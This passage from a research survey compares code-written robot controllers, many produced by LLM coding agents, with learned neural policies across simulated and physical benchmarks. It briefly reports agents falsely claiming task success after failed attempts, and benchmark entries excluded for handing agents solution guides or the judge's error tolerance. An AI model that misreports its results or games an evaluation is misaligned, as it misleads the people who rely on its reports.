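In both of these methods, a person chose the structure of the formula and the computer searched only for the numbers. Searching for the structure as well is much harder, because the search has no slope to follow and, as Qiu and Zhu (2022) point out in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, must cover an enormous space.

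Suppose that a formula can use the four arithmetic operations, and that each of its inputs is one of HalfCheetah's 17 readings or a constant. A formula with $n$ operations has $n + 1$ inputs. If $C_n$ is the number of ways to place the brackets, the number of candidate formulas is

$$C_n \cdot 4^n \cdot 18^{\,n+1}$$

This gives 1,296 formulas with one operation, about 1.5 trillion with five, and about $10^{24}$ with ten. Many are duplicates, such as $a + b$ and $b + a$, but removing them still leaves too many of the longer formulas to test. A computer testing a thousand formulas per second would need about 46 years to test those with five operations, and HalfCheetah needs a formula for each of its six motors.

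One way to use gradients in the search for formulas is to train a network to write them. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) trains a network that generates a formula one symbol at a time. The search adjusts the network's weights instead of stepping directly from one formula to another. The finished policy consists only of the formula, so the network isn't needed to run it.

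Another approach uses a neural policy as a guide. PROPEL, the method that Verma and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a program and repeats three steps:

1. Add a network's output to the program's output, and train the network by gradient descent to improve the combination.
2. Fit a new program to imitate the combination, using DAgger.
3. Discard the network and start again from the new program.

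If no program in the class can copy the combination, step 2 keeps only the part of the improvement that a program can express. The next network starts from that program, so it stays close to what a program can do. Ordinary distillation lacks this protection because it copies one finished network, whose strategy may be very different from that of any short program.

Verma and colleagues prove that the average performance of PROPEL's programs approaches that of the best program in the class, within a margin that depends on the imitation errors and on bias in the gradient estimates. The errors do not build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, which is a strong assumption for a robot. Even if it holds, the guarantee covers only the search gap, so PROPEL will return a poor program if the best one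 in the class is poor.

### Language models as control engineers

A language model can propose a sensible structure without trying trillions of them, because its training text describes how engineers build controllers. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025), an early example, reports programs that performed about as well as neural policies trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on two standard control benchmarks.

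In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list quantities that might matter, such as the body's posture, the difference between the legs and a repeating clock signal. ARS then fits the weights that turn those quantities into torques. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policy ran 213 metres in an episode and scored 3,959. That score is far above the 893 of a planner that used the true simulator, but well below SAC's and even below the 5,024 of the plain linear policies from 2018, which may have had more training.

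Several of the other controllers barely moved. Hopper covered 1.5 metres in 1,000 steps, and Walker2d covered 3.1 metres. Humanoid finished slightly behind its starting point, and its survival bonus of 512 points implies that it fell after about 100 steps. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus accounts for much of these returns.

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, asked a coding agent to keep improving a controller for Ant without training a network. Its first attempt, a set of leg oscillators, scored 2,292. Steering feedback and more complicated waves raised this to 3,162, and a broad search over the parameters gave no reliable improvement. The agent then added model predictive control. At every step, the program tried dozens of small corrections in a copy of the simulator and applied the best one, which raised the average to 6,006. A similar design scored 11,837 on HalfCheetah,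 within the range of SAC networks. These programs are explicit code but no longer short formulas. They also plan with an almost perfect model of the environment they are tested in, and a physical robot has no such model.

The most thorough test is *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Three Anthropic coding agents had one hour per attempt to write a controller as a single Python file, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. To pass, a program had to cover a set distance and earn at least 90% of a trained network's return, on starting conditions the agent had not seen.

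| Robot | Network's return | Best program's return | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,532 | 3,450 | 1 of 9 |
| Walker2d | 4,701 | 5,265 | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 6,315 | 3 of 9 |

The passes show that programs can do as well as these networks, but a good program is still hard to find in an hour, as the failures show. The difficulty of finding one is clearer in a second experiment, where agents had to make Humanoid walk 15 metres. They succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts when they started from an empty controller, and in 7 of 9 when they started from a program that already made it walk 8 metres.

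The networks in this comparison are not especially strong. Each is a single trained copy, and the Humanoid network's return of 5,579 is not far above the 5,000 it could earn by standing still. The best linear policy from 2018 scored 11,600, more than twice as much, though on an older version of the robot.

Across 199 attempts on the three robots, every controller the agents submitted was one of a few established types. The passing Hopper programs and two of the three passing Walker2d programs were linear policies with a clock signal added. The passing Humanoid programs were textbook walking controllers such as SIMBICON, which cycles through a few target poses and adjusts the legs to keep the body balanced.

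A good program can behave quite differently from a good network. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) compared a program with a PPO network at controlling the flow around a cylinder. The program's action was within 0.05 of the network's in only 22% of the sampled states. A search that only imitates networks could miss programs like this one.

### When the physics changes

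Wei and colleagues then tested the successful programs under four changes to the simulation: a torso 20% heavier, friction 30% lower, motors 20% weaker or gravity 10% stronger. The highest-scoring programs for Hopper and Walker2d, both linear, failed every run under all four changes. When controlled by networks, Hopper also never stayed upright under two of the changes, and Walker2d fell when its motors were weakened. A slower SIMBICON program for Walker2d, with a return of 3,254, passed every run under all four changes.

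On Humanoid, robustness did not require a lower return. When the task required both speed and robustness, 2 of 9 attempts produced a program that succeeded, with returns of 6,027 and 5,624. With motors 20% weaker, these two programs kept walking in 94% and 100% of runs, compared with 62.5% for the SAC network. A second network, trained on randomly varied physics to make it more robust, failed the same combined test.

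The ranking reversed under stronger pushes of 100 newtons. A network trained with varied physics, pushes, sensor noise and delays succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best program. Each agent had only an hour and started from scratch, so this gap may also be due to limited search. To find out, Wei and colleagues suggest letting agents build on one another's attempts.

All these simulated robots have an easier job than real ones. They move over flat ground or through uniform fluid, and their policies receive joint angles and speeds directly. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks are more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning to walk. Some of the linear policies for Humanoid hopped on one leg or travelled backwards and still earned high returns.

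A formula that takes only joint readings as input can't react to a stair until the robot's foot hits it. Detecting the stair sooner requires a camera and a way to interpret its images, and Weng doubts that hand-written code can handle complex perception. He proposes using small networks to recognise objects and estimate their positions, and code for the rules that act on those estimates.

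## How far does perception limit programs that work from images?

A program that works from camera images can act only on what its perception functions return, and perception errors have caused many failures in robot manipulation. This limit can shrink as agents improve. In March 2026, the best coding-agent system on one set of seven simulated tabletop tasks succeeded in 68% of trials. By October, a newer agent had reached 99% on the same tasks, still using camera images and depth. Success rates remain much lower when the agent has no depth camera or must carry out long tasks in a kitchen.

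A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and no single number represents an object such as a mug. A programmer could write `if image[212][340][0] > 140: close_gripper()`, but the rule would fail if someone moved the mug or switched on a lamp. A neural network handles such changes by combining all the pixels through a very large number of trained weights. A readable program needs named quantities, such as the position of the mug and the width of its handle, so something has to extract them from the image first.

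### From an image to a grasp

Fu and colleagues publish many of the programs that coding agents wrote for CaP-X, which make it possible to follow a single grasp. In simplified form:

```
mask   = segment(image, "red cube")              # which pixels show the cube
points = to_world(mask, depth, camera)           # where those pixels are in space
grasp  = best_downward(plan_grasp(depth, mask))  # where to put the gripper
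joints = solve_ik(grasp)                         # joint angles that put it there
move_to(joints); close_gripper(); lift()
```

The first line calls SAM 3, a neural network that outlines whatever a phrase describes. It returns one or more outlines with confidence scores, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In one set of tests, when asked for the alphabet soup can, SAM 3 often outlined the tomato sauce can next to it. With the wrong outline, the robot can deliver the wrong can even if every later step works perfectly. The robot put the soup in the basket in only 2% of trials in one version of the task and 4% in another.

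The second line combines the outline with a depth image, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel. For a pixel in column $u$ and row $v$, the position relative to the camera is

$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,z}{f}$$

where $z$ is the depth, $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose that $f = 600$ and the cube is one metre away. An outline that sits 12 pixels too far to the right puts the cube 2 cm too far to the right. If the depth reading is 2 cm too long at a pixel 300 columns from the centre, the error is 2 cm in distance and another 1 cm sideways. An outline that spills over the edge of the cube also picks up patches of table. One of the published programs guards against such stray points by ignoring the highest and lowest 2% when it estimates an object's top and bottom.

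The positions a program gets from images are relative to the camera, so the program must convert them to the robot's coordinates using the camera's position and angle. If the recorded angle is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of an object a metre away will be off by about 1.7 cm.

The third line chooses a *pose* (a position and an orientation) for the gripper. Another neural network, Contact-GraspNet, proposes many poses and scores them, but the scores don't depend on the task. One agent wrote a filter that rejected grasps from the side, because grasps from above are more reliable on a tabletop. If no grasp passed, the filter fell back on the one with the highest score. In crowded scenes where the camera did not point straight down, many of the proposed grasps came in at an angle, and the arm often knocked over neighbouring objects on its way.

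*Inverse kinematics*, the fourth line, finds joint angles that put the gripper in the chosen pose. The CaP-X function refines its answer up to 15 times and returns the last one, without reporting how close the gripper will get. The arm then moves to a point above the cube, descends, closes its fingers and lifts. By this time the image is several seconds old. If the fingers pushed the cube out of place on the way down, a script that doesn't take another image will still move the empty gripper to the shelf.

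Small losses add up along such a chain. If six stages each work 95% of the time, independently of each other, the whole grasp works 74% of the time. If the program could always detect a failure and retry once under the same conditions, success would rise to 93%. But detecting a failure also depends on perception. *CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a robot had successfully lifted an object, but a segmentation check wrongly reported it missing.

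### When the object list leaves something out

The Atari experiments described earlier avoided this chain by using a list of object positions instead of pixels. That removes measurement errors, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list.

A list of positions from a single frame of Pong omits the ball's direction. No decision tree, however large, can recover the direction from that list, so the designer must add the ball's velocity or its previous position. An omission can be less obvious in Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out and a gauge on the screen shows how much is left. A policy that receives a list of every submarine, shark and diver but not the gauge can't determine when to surface. A program with memory could partly make up for this by counting the steps since it last surfaced, but only if its author knew that oxygen mattered.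 A network that reads the pixels does receive the gauge, although it still has to learn what the gauge means.

An omission is harder to diagnose than a bad measurement. If the measured list and the oracle list both lack the gauge, the program does equally badly with both, and the perception gap appears to be zero. The loss is counted in the representation gap instead, so it looks like a weakness of programs in general. Listing everything would avoid omissions, but Kohler and colleagues found that policies tend to become more complicated as the number of readings grows.

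In *CodeActionBench*, a set of manipulation tests by Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), the function that plans arm movements accounts for the robot's own body but not for the table or the objects on it. It can therefore return a path that goes through a bowl, so the agent has to notice the bowl in the images.

### Taking away the designer's functions

Ready-made functions can hide how much of the work a person has already done. Early code-as-policy systems gave the language model functions such as `stack_objs_in_order()`, which leaves little of a stacking task to solve. Fu and colleagues built CaP-X to measure the effect of this help. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each task at each of these levels:

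| Level | Scene information | Functions | Feedback for another try |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Oracle state | High-level | None |
| S2 | Cameras | High-level | None |
| S3 | Cameras | Low-level, with usage examples | None |
| S4 | Cameras | Low-level, without examples | None |
| M1 | Cameras | High-level | Printed output and errors |
| M2 | Cameras | High-level | As M1, plus the camera image |
| M3 | Cameras | High-level | As M1, plus a description of the scene in words |
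| M4 | Cameras | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

At the high level, one call finds a named object and returns a grasp for it, whereas at the low level the agent has to write the code for every step from the object's outline to the joint angles.

Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. Code crashes explain only part of the difference. The step from S2 to S1 isolates perception, because the functions stay the same and only the source of the scene information changes. The steps from S4 to S2 measure how much the designer's functions help.

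Even the low-level functions include some human design that helps the program. The published code for `plan_grasp` has separate settings for one of the seven tasks, handing an object from one arm to the other. The inverse kinematics function automatically allows for the 10.7 cm between the wrist and the point where the fingers grip. An engineer would want both features.

For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions. They needed less than a day for lifting or stacking cubes, and two to three weeks for each of the harder tasks, such as fitting a part onto a peg. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials, while the best models, with a single try at the lowest level, averaged only a little over 30%. The 88.5% appears to cover just six tasks. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) lists the human scores by task, and they average 82.6% when the seventh task,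 re-stacking cubes, is included.

Most models succeeded more often when they could see their program's output and try again. Adding the camera image then lowered success, which Fu and colleagues suspect is because models have rarely trained on code and pictures of physical tasks together. Success rose again when a separate vision-language model described what had changed in the images since the last attempt. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions than it had using high-level ones and a single try, so repeated visual feedback can replace some of the help that designers provide through high-level functions.

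An agent called CaP-Agent0 combines these findings. It uses low-level functions and written descriptions of the scene, and merges nine candidate programs into one. It also has a library of nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs for the same seven tasks, so it started with some code that had already worked on them.

| Task | Human program | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93% | 97% |
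| Stack two cubes | 73% | 98% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 100% |
| Fit a part onto a peg | 80% | 0% |
| Re-stack cubes | 47% | 89% |
| Lift with two arms | 94% | 74% |
| Hand over between arms | 91% | 20% |

The agent led in stacking, but it could inspect the result and write new code, while the human programs were fixed scripts. The comparison is therefore evidence about the value of checking the result and trying again, and doesn't show that the agent writes better code than a roboticist. In 20 stacking trials with Gemini 3 Pro, trials averaged 20 seconds with one try and high-level functions, and 114 seconds with repeated tries and descriptions.

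Two tests on a simulated wheeled humanoid illustrate how a second look helps. The robot had to find and pick up a radio from a table and a drinks can from the floor, with 25 trials each. With the radio, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 56% of trials and the human-written program in 36%, a difference of only five trials. The robot often drove too close to the radio to see it properly, and the agent recovered by backing up for a better view. With the can, both succeeded in 72% of trials. An agent with low-level functions and a single try succeeded in 24% of trials with the radio and 32% with the can.

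Fu and colleagues also compared CaP-Agent0 with three vision-language-action models on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar scenes and instructions to expose memorised behaviour. When objects swapped places, the best of the learned models, $\pi_{0.5}$, averaged 25% and the agent 20%. When the instruction named a different object, the agent averaged 16% and $\pi_{0.5}$ less than 1%. The other two learned models averaged zero throughout. The agent was better at following changed instructions but not at handling moved objects. Fu and colleagues blame its failures with moved objects on poor segmentation, poor grasps and motion planning that ignored obstacles.

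Another experiment suggests that programs for simple tasks can be developed without vision. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model to write better robot code by rewarding it when the code worked. They used oracle state instead of camera images during training, because vision errors can make correct code fail and so penalize the model for writing it. They then tested the model with cameras. Success at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation, and from 12% to 76% over 25 trials on a physical arm, where a human-written program reached 84%. The model's main problem had therefore been putting actions in the right order. Before training, its programs often tried to place a cube that the robot had not picked up.

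### Without depth or specialist vision

CaP-X agents rely heavily on SAM 3, Contact-GraspNet and the depth camera. In September 2026, Lyu and colleagues withheld all three from an agent controlling a simulated two-armed robot. The 25 tasks included hanging a mug on a rack, opening a microwave and lifting a pot by both handles. The agent received colour images from one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and had to choose the relevant pixels and work out the distances itself. It could call functions for the geometry and the arm movements.

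An agent can find a distance by *triangulation*. It moves the wrist camera, finds the same point in the images from before and after, and measures how far the point has shifted. In the simplest case, where the camera moves sideways by a distance $b$ and the point shifts by $d$ pixels, the depth is

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

With a focal length of $f = 300$ pixels and a baseline of $b = 5$ cm, a point 30 cm away shifts by 50 pixels between the two views. If an agent misjudges that shift by one pixel, its depth estimate is off by roughly 6 mm, which may not matter for a pot but could for a mug handle.

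The other common method is touch. The agent lowers the gripper until a finger makes contact to find the height of a surface. It can then calculate where the line of sight through a chosen pixel meets that surface. Touching can disturb the scene, and the contact sensor doesn't identify what the finger has touched. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, used triangulation in all 75 of its attempts and touch in only six. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 relied mainly on touch.

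Nine combinations of model and agent software attempted each of the 25 tasks three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts and solved 22 tasks at least once. Opus 5 came next with 49.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 was last with 2.7%. Astra used OpenAI's own agent software, so its lead over Opus 5 may not be due to the model alone. However, Opus 5's success rate differed by only four percentage points between the two sets of agent software it ran under.

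Lyu and colleagues traced each of the 491 failures to the earliest stage that went wrong. In 280 of them, nothing confirmed that the gripper had reached the right place. In 77, the robot never gained confirmed control of the object. In another 122, it reached the place where it had to act but did not achieve the required result, or achieved it and then lost it. Six attempts failed only because the gripper was in the wrong final state, and six remain unexplained. Most of the weaker models' failures were of the first kind, compared with only eight of Astra's 20.

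Lyu and colleagues warn that the stages do not identify causes, so the 280 may not all be failures of vision. An agent may see the mug correctly but choose a pose that the arm cannot reach, or run out of time before getting there. The tasks were possible, since scripts written with full knowledge of the scene solved all 25 through the same functions and within the same limits. Astra's shortfall of 27 points is therefore due to some mixture of perception and search, in the terms used earlier. Running Astra's own programs on oracle state would help separate the two, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

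Agents also misjudge whether they have finished. Opus 5, running on the researchers' own software, wrongly reported success in 13 of its 38 failed attempts, and Astra did so in 3 of 20. A false report of success ends the attempt, so the agent loses any remaining chance to correct the error. Many other agents never reported whether they had succeeded, usually because they reached a limit on time or function calls first.

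### A fixed ceiling or a rising one?

Perception can limit how well a program performs. If two scenes produce identical measurements but require different actions, no program that acts only on those measurements can get both right. This limit applies to a fixed set of measurements, and a robot can usually collect more by moving the camera, touching the object or checking after each step.

In *CaAP*, Huang and colleagues used SAM 3, a pointing model and depth images, much as CaP-Agent0 does. Their programs choose which movements to record, and can stop and hand control back to the language model when something looks wrong. The system succeeded in 49.6% of attempts on the LIBERO-PRO tasks where CaP-Agent0 averaged 18.0%. It also used a different language model, so better monitoring may not explain the whole gain. Still, in 480 of the 3,000 attempts the robot undid a goal it had already reached,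 and in 350 of those it achieved the goal again.

After 15 practice trials on each task, Huang and colleagues froze the best program they had found and ran it without further calls to the language model. The frozen programs reached the goal at some point in 73.1% of runs, compared with 53.9% before practice. The vision tools had not changed, so much of the earlier shortfall was a search gap, meaning that better programs for the same tools existed but had not yet been found.

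Chu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the limit on performance can be raised. In October 2026, they gave Claude Opus 5 a terminal on the robot's computer, the documentation for its standard control software and a few basic tools. The agent received colour and depth images as files, with no special functions for finding objects or planning grasps. It wrote its own code to process sensor data in about 97% of episodes. It averaged 99.0% on the seven CaP-X tasks, including 94% on the handover and 100% on fitting the part to the peg, where CaP-Agent0 had scored zero. On a wider set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, it reached 87.0%.

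That zero was clearly not a limit of cameras or code. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better vision, because the language model, the functions and the way of working all changed together. The harm from raw images may also have been temporary. Opus 5 opens the image files directly and does very well, so the earlier result probably reflects the models of the time or how they received the images.

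Programs can succeed often at some tasks on physical robots, even though the cameras are noisier than simulated ones. The programs in *ACE-CaP-0*, developed through practice on the robot, succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials across eight tasks. Plugging in a charger takes accurate positioning, and the programs did it in all 30 attempts. Packing bread was the least reliable task, with 25 successes out of 30.

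The Opus 5 agent still often fails in harder scenes. It succeeded only 28.1% of the time on one set of multi-step kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, where the robot must also move around. That figure does not separate vision errors from bad plans, so it can't show how much perception still limits performance. The evidence so far suggests that better models and more careful looking reduce this limit, and that it has almost disappeared for some tabletop tasks with a depth camera.

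Part of the improvement comes from having a language model do more of the work while the robot is running, which makes the policy slower and harder to inspect. In *CodeActionBench*, Astra's median attempt took about eight minutes for 33 seconds of simulated time. Huang and colleagues froze the program, which removes the language model's delay and leaves fixed rules to inspect, but the program still depends on its vision networks to outline the right soup can.

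## Do programs still trail learned policies at manipulation?

In simulation, programs no longer trail learned policies on most manipulation tasks. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-arm tasks, a fixed library of code succeeded in 70% of episodes in October 2026, twice the rate of the best purely learned policy on the leaderboard in early November. The ranking on physical robots is unknown because the researchers who tested programs on them did not run learned policies on the same tasks. The programs did well at jobs lasting a minute or two, such as plugging in a charger, while the best evidence for learned policies comes from hours of continuous work, such as folding laundry.

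### Why contact seemed to favour learning

Roboticists long expected programs to do well at moving rigid objects between known positions. They expected learned *visuomotor* policies, which map camera images directly to movements, to outperform programs on tasks where contact or soft objects mattered.

Friction is one reason to expect this. A gripper that pinches an object between two fingers can hold its weight only if

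$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $N$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ is the object's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, work through the case of a robot picking up a glass cup. With $\mu = 0.5$ and at most 15 newtons per finger, the gripper can hold about 1.5 kg, which is plenty for a cup. But the grip must also stop the cup from tipping. Water in the cup doubles its assumed mass, and a pinch on the rim must then reach 26 mm down the side instead of 13 mm. An ordinary camera doesn't measure friction or mass, so the author of a program has to supply them or find them by experiment. A network trained on demonstrations can pick up a suitable grip without anyone writing the numbers down.

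Cloth is harder still. Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, but a shirt modelled as a 20-by-20 grid of points needs 1,200, and folds hide many of those points from the cameras.

Results from earlier in 2026 fitted this expectation. CaP-Agent0, the coding agent from March, never managed to fit a part onto a peg. In mid-October, *EmbodiedEvo* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent that wrote code during the task still had difficulty with fine insertion and liquid handling.

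### Fixed code on 42 tasks

*RoboDojo* (2026) introduced the benchmark in July. Its tasks fall into five groups:

- *Memory* tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier, such as which colour of block is under which cup.
- *Precision* tasks include inserting a key and fastening screws.
- *Long-Horizon* tasks have many stages, such as putting scattered bottles into a bin.
- *Generalization* tasks vary the objects and surroundings.
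- *Open* tasks give new instructions that call for skills found elsewhere in the training data.

Hu and colleagues call their approach Code-Only-as-Policy (COAP). The program receives three colour camera streams, the positions of the robot's arms and the instruction. It gets no depth images and uses no language model, VLA or segmentation network while the robot is working.

COAP finds objects with geometry instead. It first works out which pixels show the robot's own arms and ignores them. It then looks for regions that differ in colour from the table, takes the lower edge of each region, and assumes that this edge touches the table. If the camera is at $c$ and the line of sight through a pixel has direction $d$, that line meets a table of height $z_0$ at

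$$p = c + \lambda d, \qquad \lambda = \frac{z_0 - c_z}{d_z}$$

If the camera is one metre above the table and $d = (0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8)$, then $\lambda = 1.25$ and the point is 75 cm in front of the camera. If the edge were really 2 cm above the table, perhaps because the object was resting on a book, the computed point would be 1.5 cm too far away. Finally, the program tries the object's known three-dimensional shape at different positions and angles near $p$ and keeps the best match.

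Coding agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and debugged all the code. During development, they could compare the program's measurements with the simulator's true values, but the finished program could not access those values. A change went into the library only if it increased successes on separate validation layouts by more than the usual variation between runs.

The official test has three sets of 50 layouts for each task. The table compares COAP's success rates, in percent, with those of the best earlier entry in each of three categories: PhysicalRSI, an agent that directs a VLA; Awomo-0.5, a *world action model* (a learned policy that also models how the scene will change); and Simate-beta, a VLA.

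| Task group | Tasks | COAP | PhysicalRSI | Awomo-0.5 | Simate-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6 | 89.9 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 33.0 |
| Precision | 8 | 75.1 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| Generalization | 12 | 65.7 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
| Open | 8 | 64.1 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | 56.4 | 37.3 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
| Average of groups | 42 | 70.24 | 31.38 | 29.64 | 27.96 |

The Open scores favor COAP because the coding agents wrote programs for seven of the eight Open tasks, which the benchmark uses to test whether a policy can apply its training to an unfamiliar request. Excluding the Open tasks changes the results little. COAP averages 71.8% without them, and each of the other three averages about 31% to 33%.

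Learned policies are also known to handle unfamiliar requests poorly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different visible object. On a real robot, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ went for the object from the original instruction in 80.8% of trials and for the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. The researchers could recover the requested object's name from the networks' internal activity, but this information rarely determined the action. A program that passes the name to a search function avoids this problem, although it can still fail to recognise the object.

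COAP does worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Half of the Generalization layouts are randomised, with new objects, a new room and up to 20 distracting items. Its success rate was 77.3% on the standard layouts and 54.1% on the randomised ones. Even 54.1% is higher than any learned policy's average over both kinds of layout in the Generalization group.

COAP also did worse on long tasks. It succeeded 52.0% of the time on tasks with a limit of 900 steps or more, compared with about 78% on shorter ones. Simate-beta succeeded 22.1% of the time on the long tasks.

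### Why the code fails

In one comparison, the same programs succeeded in 63% of episodes using measured state and 83% using oracle state, which gives exact positions. Perception errors therefore account for a little over half of the failures. Better vision code could close much of this gap without changing the decision rules.

Hu and colleagues also read failed episodes to find the smallest change that would have prevented each one. They attributed 62% of the failures to errors in perception or contact, and 37% to incomplete logic or poor design. In the first group, one program misidentified a dartboard as a headset, and in another episode the gripper closed on the hem of a shirt and the cloth slipped out. In the second group, a function stopped after one push even though its check showed that the cube was still turned the wrong way, and a fixed size threshold discarded a small watch. These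 labels are judgements, because a program's records contain only its measurements, which may not match what happened.

The programs often detect problems but seldom recover from them. Among validation episodes where something went wrong, the program detected the problem in 76%, tried another method in 34%, and went on to succeed in 12%. Second attempts worked much more often after the program dropped an object while carrying it (48%) than after it missed a grasp (17%).

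All of the tests were in simulation, which limits how far these results extend. The benchmark publishes the camera settings, the table height, and the shapes of the robot and objects, and COAP has these values built in. On a real robot, somebody would have to measure them and then retune grip widths and carrying speeds. The code also needs work for every new task. On four tasks for which the library had no program, the agents reached an average success rate of 47% on validation layouts within 15 hours. Two of the 42 tasks, plugging in a charger and storing tools in a toolbox, never got a working program and count as zero.

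The library is also large, at about 66,000 lines, of which 14,000 handle the perception, motion and manipulation that all tasks share. An engineer can trace a fault to a particular variable, as the coding agents did, but nobody could keep the whole policy in mind. COAP avoids the performance loss of a programmatic policy partly by giving up the compactness that makes a small program easy to read.

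### The leaderboard since October

Learned policies improved while Hu and colleagues were publishing. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard of 30 October, on which the VLA WALL-OSS-1.0-lite scored 34.97% and the world action model VPP2 scored 32.26%. The leader, at 68.87%, was Q0-Preview, an agent combined with a planner. COAP is not among the entries shown. Fan and colleagues list its score of 70.24% beside the leaderboard of 3 November and mark it as reported by COAP's developers, who used the benchmark's official evaluation software.

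Systems that keep using a language model during the task have scored higher. Gao and colleagues reached 85.0% in their own tests with an agent that had a page of guidance for most tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.4% for fixed programs, which would beat COAP. However, that total isn't very reliable, because the paper's text gives the Precision score as 74.0% while its table gives 91.5%, and the two disagree on other groups as well.

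According to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), the benchmark's organisers published rules for agents on 14 November and stopped ranking entries that deviate from them, for example by giving an agent a solution guide for a particular task or telling it how much error the automatic judge will tolerate. Excluding these entries could change the order of the agents, but it doesn't close the gap between COAP and the learned policies.

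Writing a lot of code does not guarantee good results. In an earlier system by Gao and colleagues, an agent produced about 78,000 lines of task-specific tools over 769 rounds of repair. Once frozen, those tools passed only 36% of the episodes that the agent had used to develop them. COAP's programs did much better, scoring 76.7% in validation and 74.9% on standard test layouts that the agents had not seen. COAP's shared library and its strict rule for accepting changes may explain the difference, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

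### Programs on physical robots

The strongest real-robot results for fixed programs come from *ACE-CaP-0*, published in November. The robot had two arms and three cameras. A coding agent developed one program for each of eight tasks. People could reset the scene at most ten times per task, and the agent could also ask a person to demonstrate a step by moving the robot's arms by hand. The researchers then froze each program and ran it 30 times.

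| Task | Successes out of 30 | Mean time (minutes) | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 30 | 1.65 | 36 |
| Plate pieces of chicken | 29 | 1.12 | 52 |
| Turn a parcel | 28 | 0.97 | 58 |
| Nest cups | 28 | 1.58 | 35 |
| Put flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 | 39 |
| Uncap a bottle | 27 | 2.23 | 24 |
| Pack a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.27 | 24 |
| Pack bread | 25 | 1.93 | 26 |

The last column is the success rate multiplied by 60 and divided by the mean time. It assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that resetting the scene takes no time, so a working robot would do somewhat worse.

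The researchers used the charger task to compare six ways of developing a program, all with the same language model. Each test again had 30 trials.

| Help available to the coding agent | Success | Development time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60.0% | 5.9 |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 73.3% | 3.8 |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 86.7% | 3.7 |
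| Advice and robot demonstrations, all given at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 |
| Robot demonstrations, then development in simulation | 0% | 3.5 |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation on request | 100% | 2.6 |

The program that the agent refined in simulation failed before reaching the socket because the robot couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind region at close range, so the agent had tuned its code to information that the robot didn't have. COAP uses no depth camera, but this failure is still a good reason not to expect its 70% on a physical robot.

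Each condition had only one development run, so the 30 trials measure how reliable one finished program is, but not how much the results would vary with a second run. If the agent had happened on a better grasp while working from written advice, the order of the first three rows could have been different. The 0% result is more informative than the gap of four successes between two kinds of demonstration, because its cause is at least partly understood.

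The programs are clearly useful, but no learned policy was tested on any of the eight tasks, so a VLA trained on the same robot might have done better or worse.

Learned policies' real-world results vary enormously by task. *SLA* (2026) describes a single policy, trained for three kinds of robot, that averaged 33.9% on 18 physical RoboDojo tasks. It always stored an object in a safe and stacked bowls 90% of the time, but it never plugged in a charger or hung up a mug. Comparing it with the eight programs would be unfair, because each program had to do only one job on one robot.

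$\pi^*_{0.6}$, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025, makes a stronger case for learning. It learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. The company reported that the model made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These results are a year old, and none of the program studies described here compared programs with $\pi^*_{0.6}$. But 30 separate trials of a program don't show whether it could work through a whole shift, with worn objects, changing light and nobody to reset the scene.

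### Speed

A success rate in simulation may not show that a policy is very slow. Gao and colleagues' agent, for example, reasons while the simulator is paused, so its thinking time doesn't count against it, but people using a physical robot would have to wait while it reasons.

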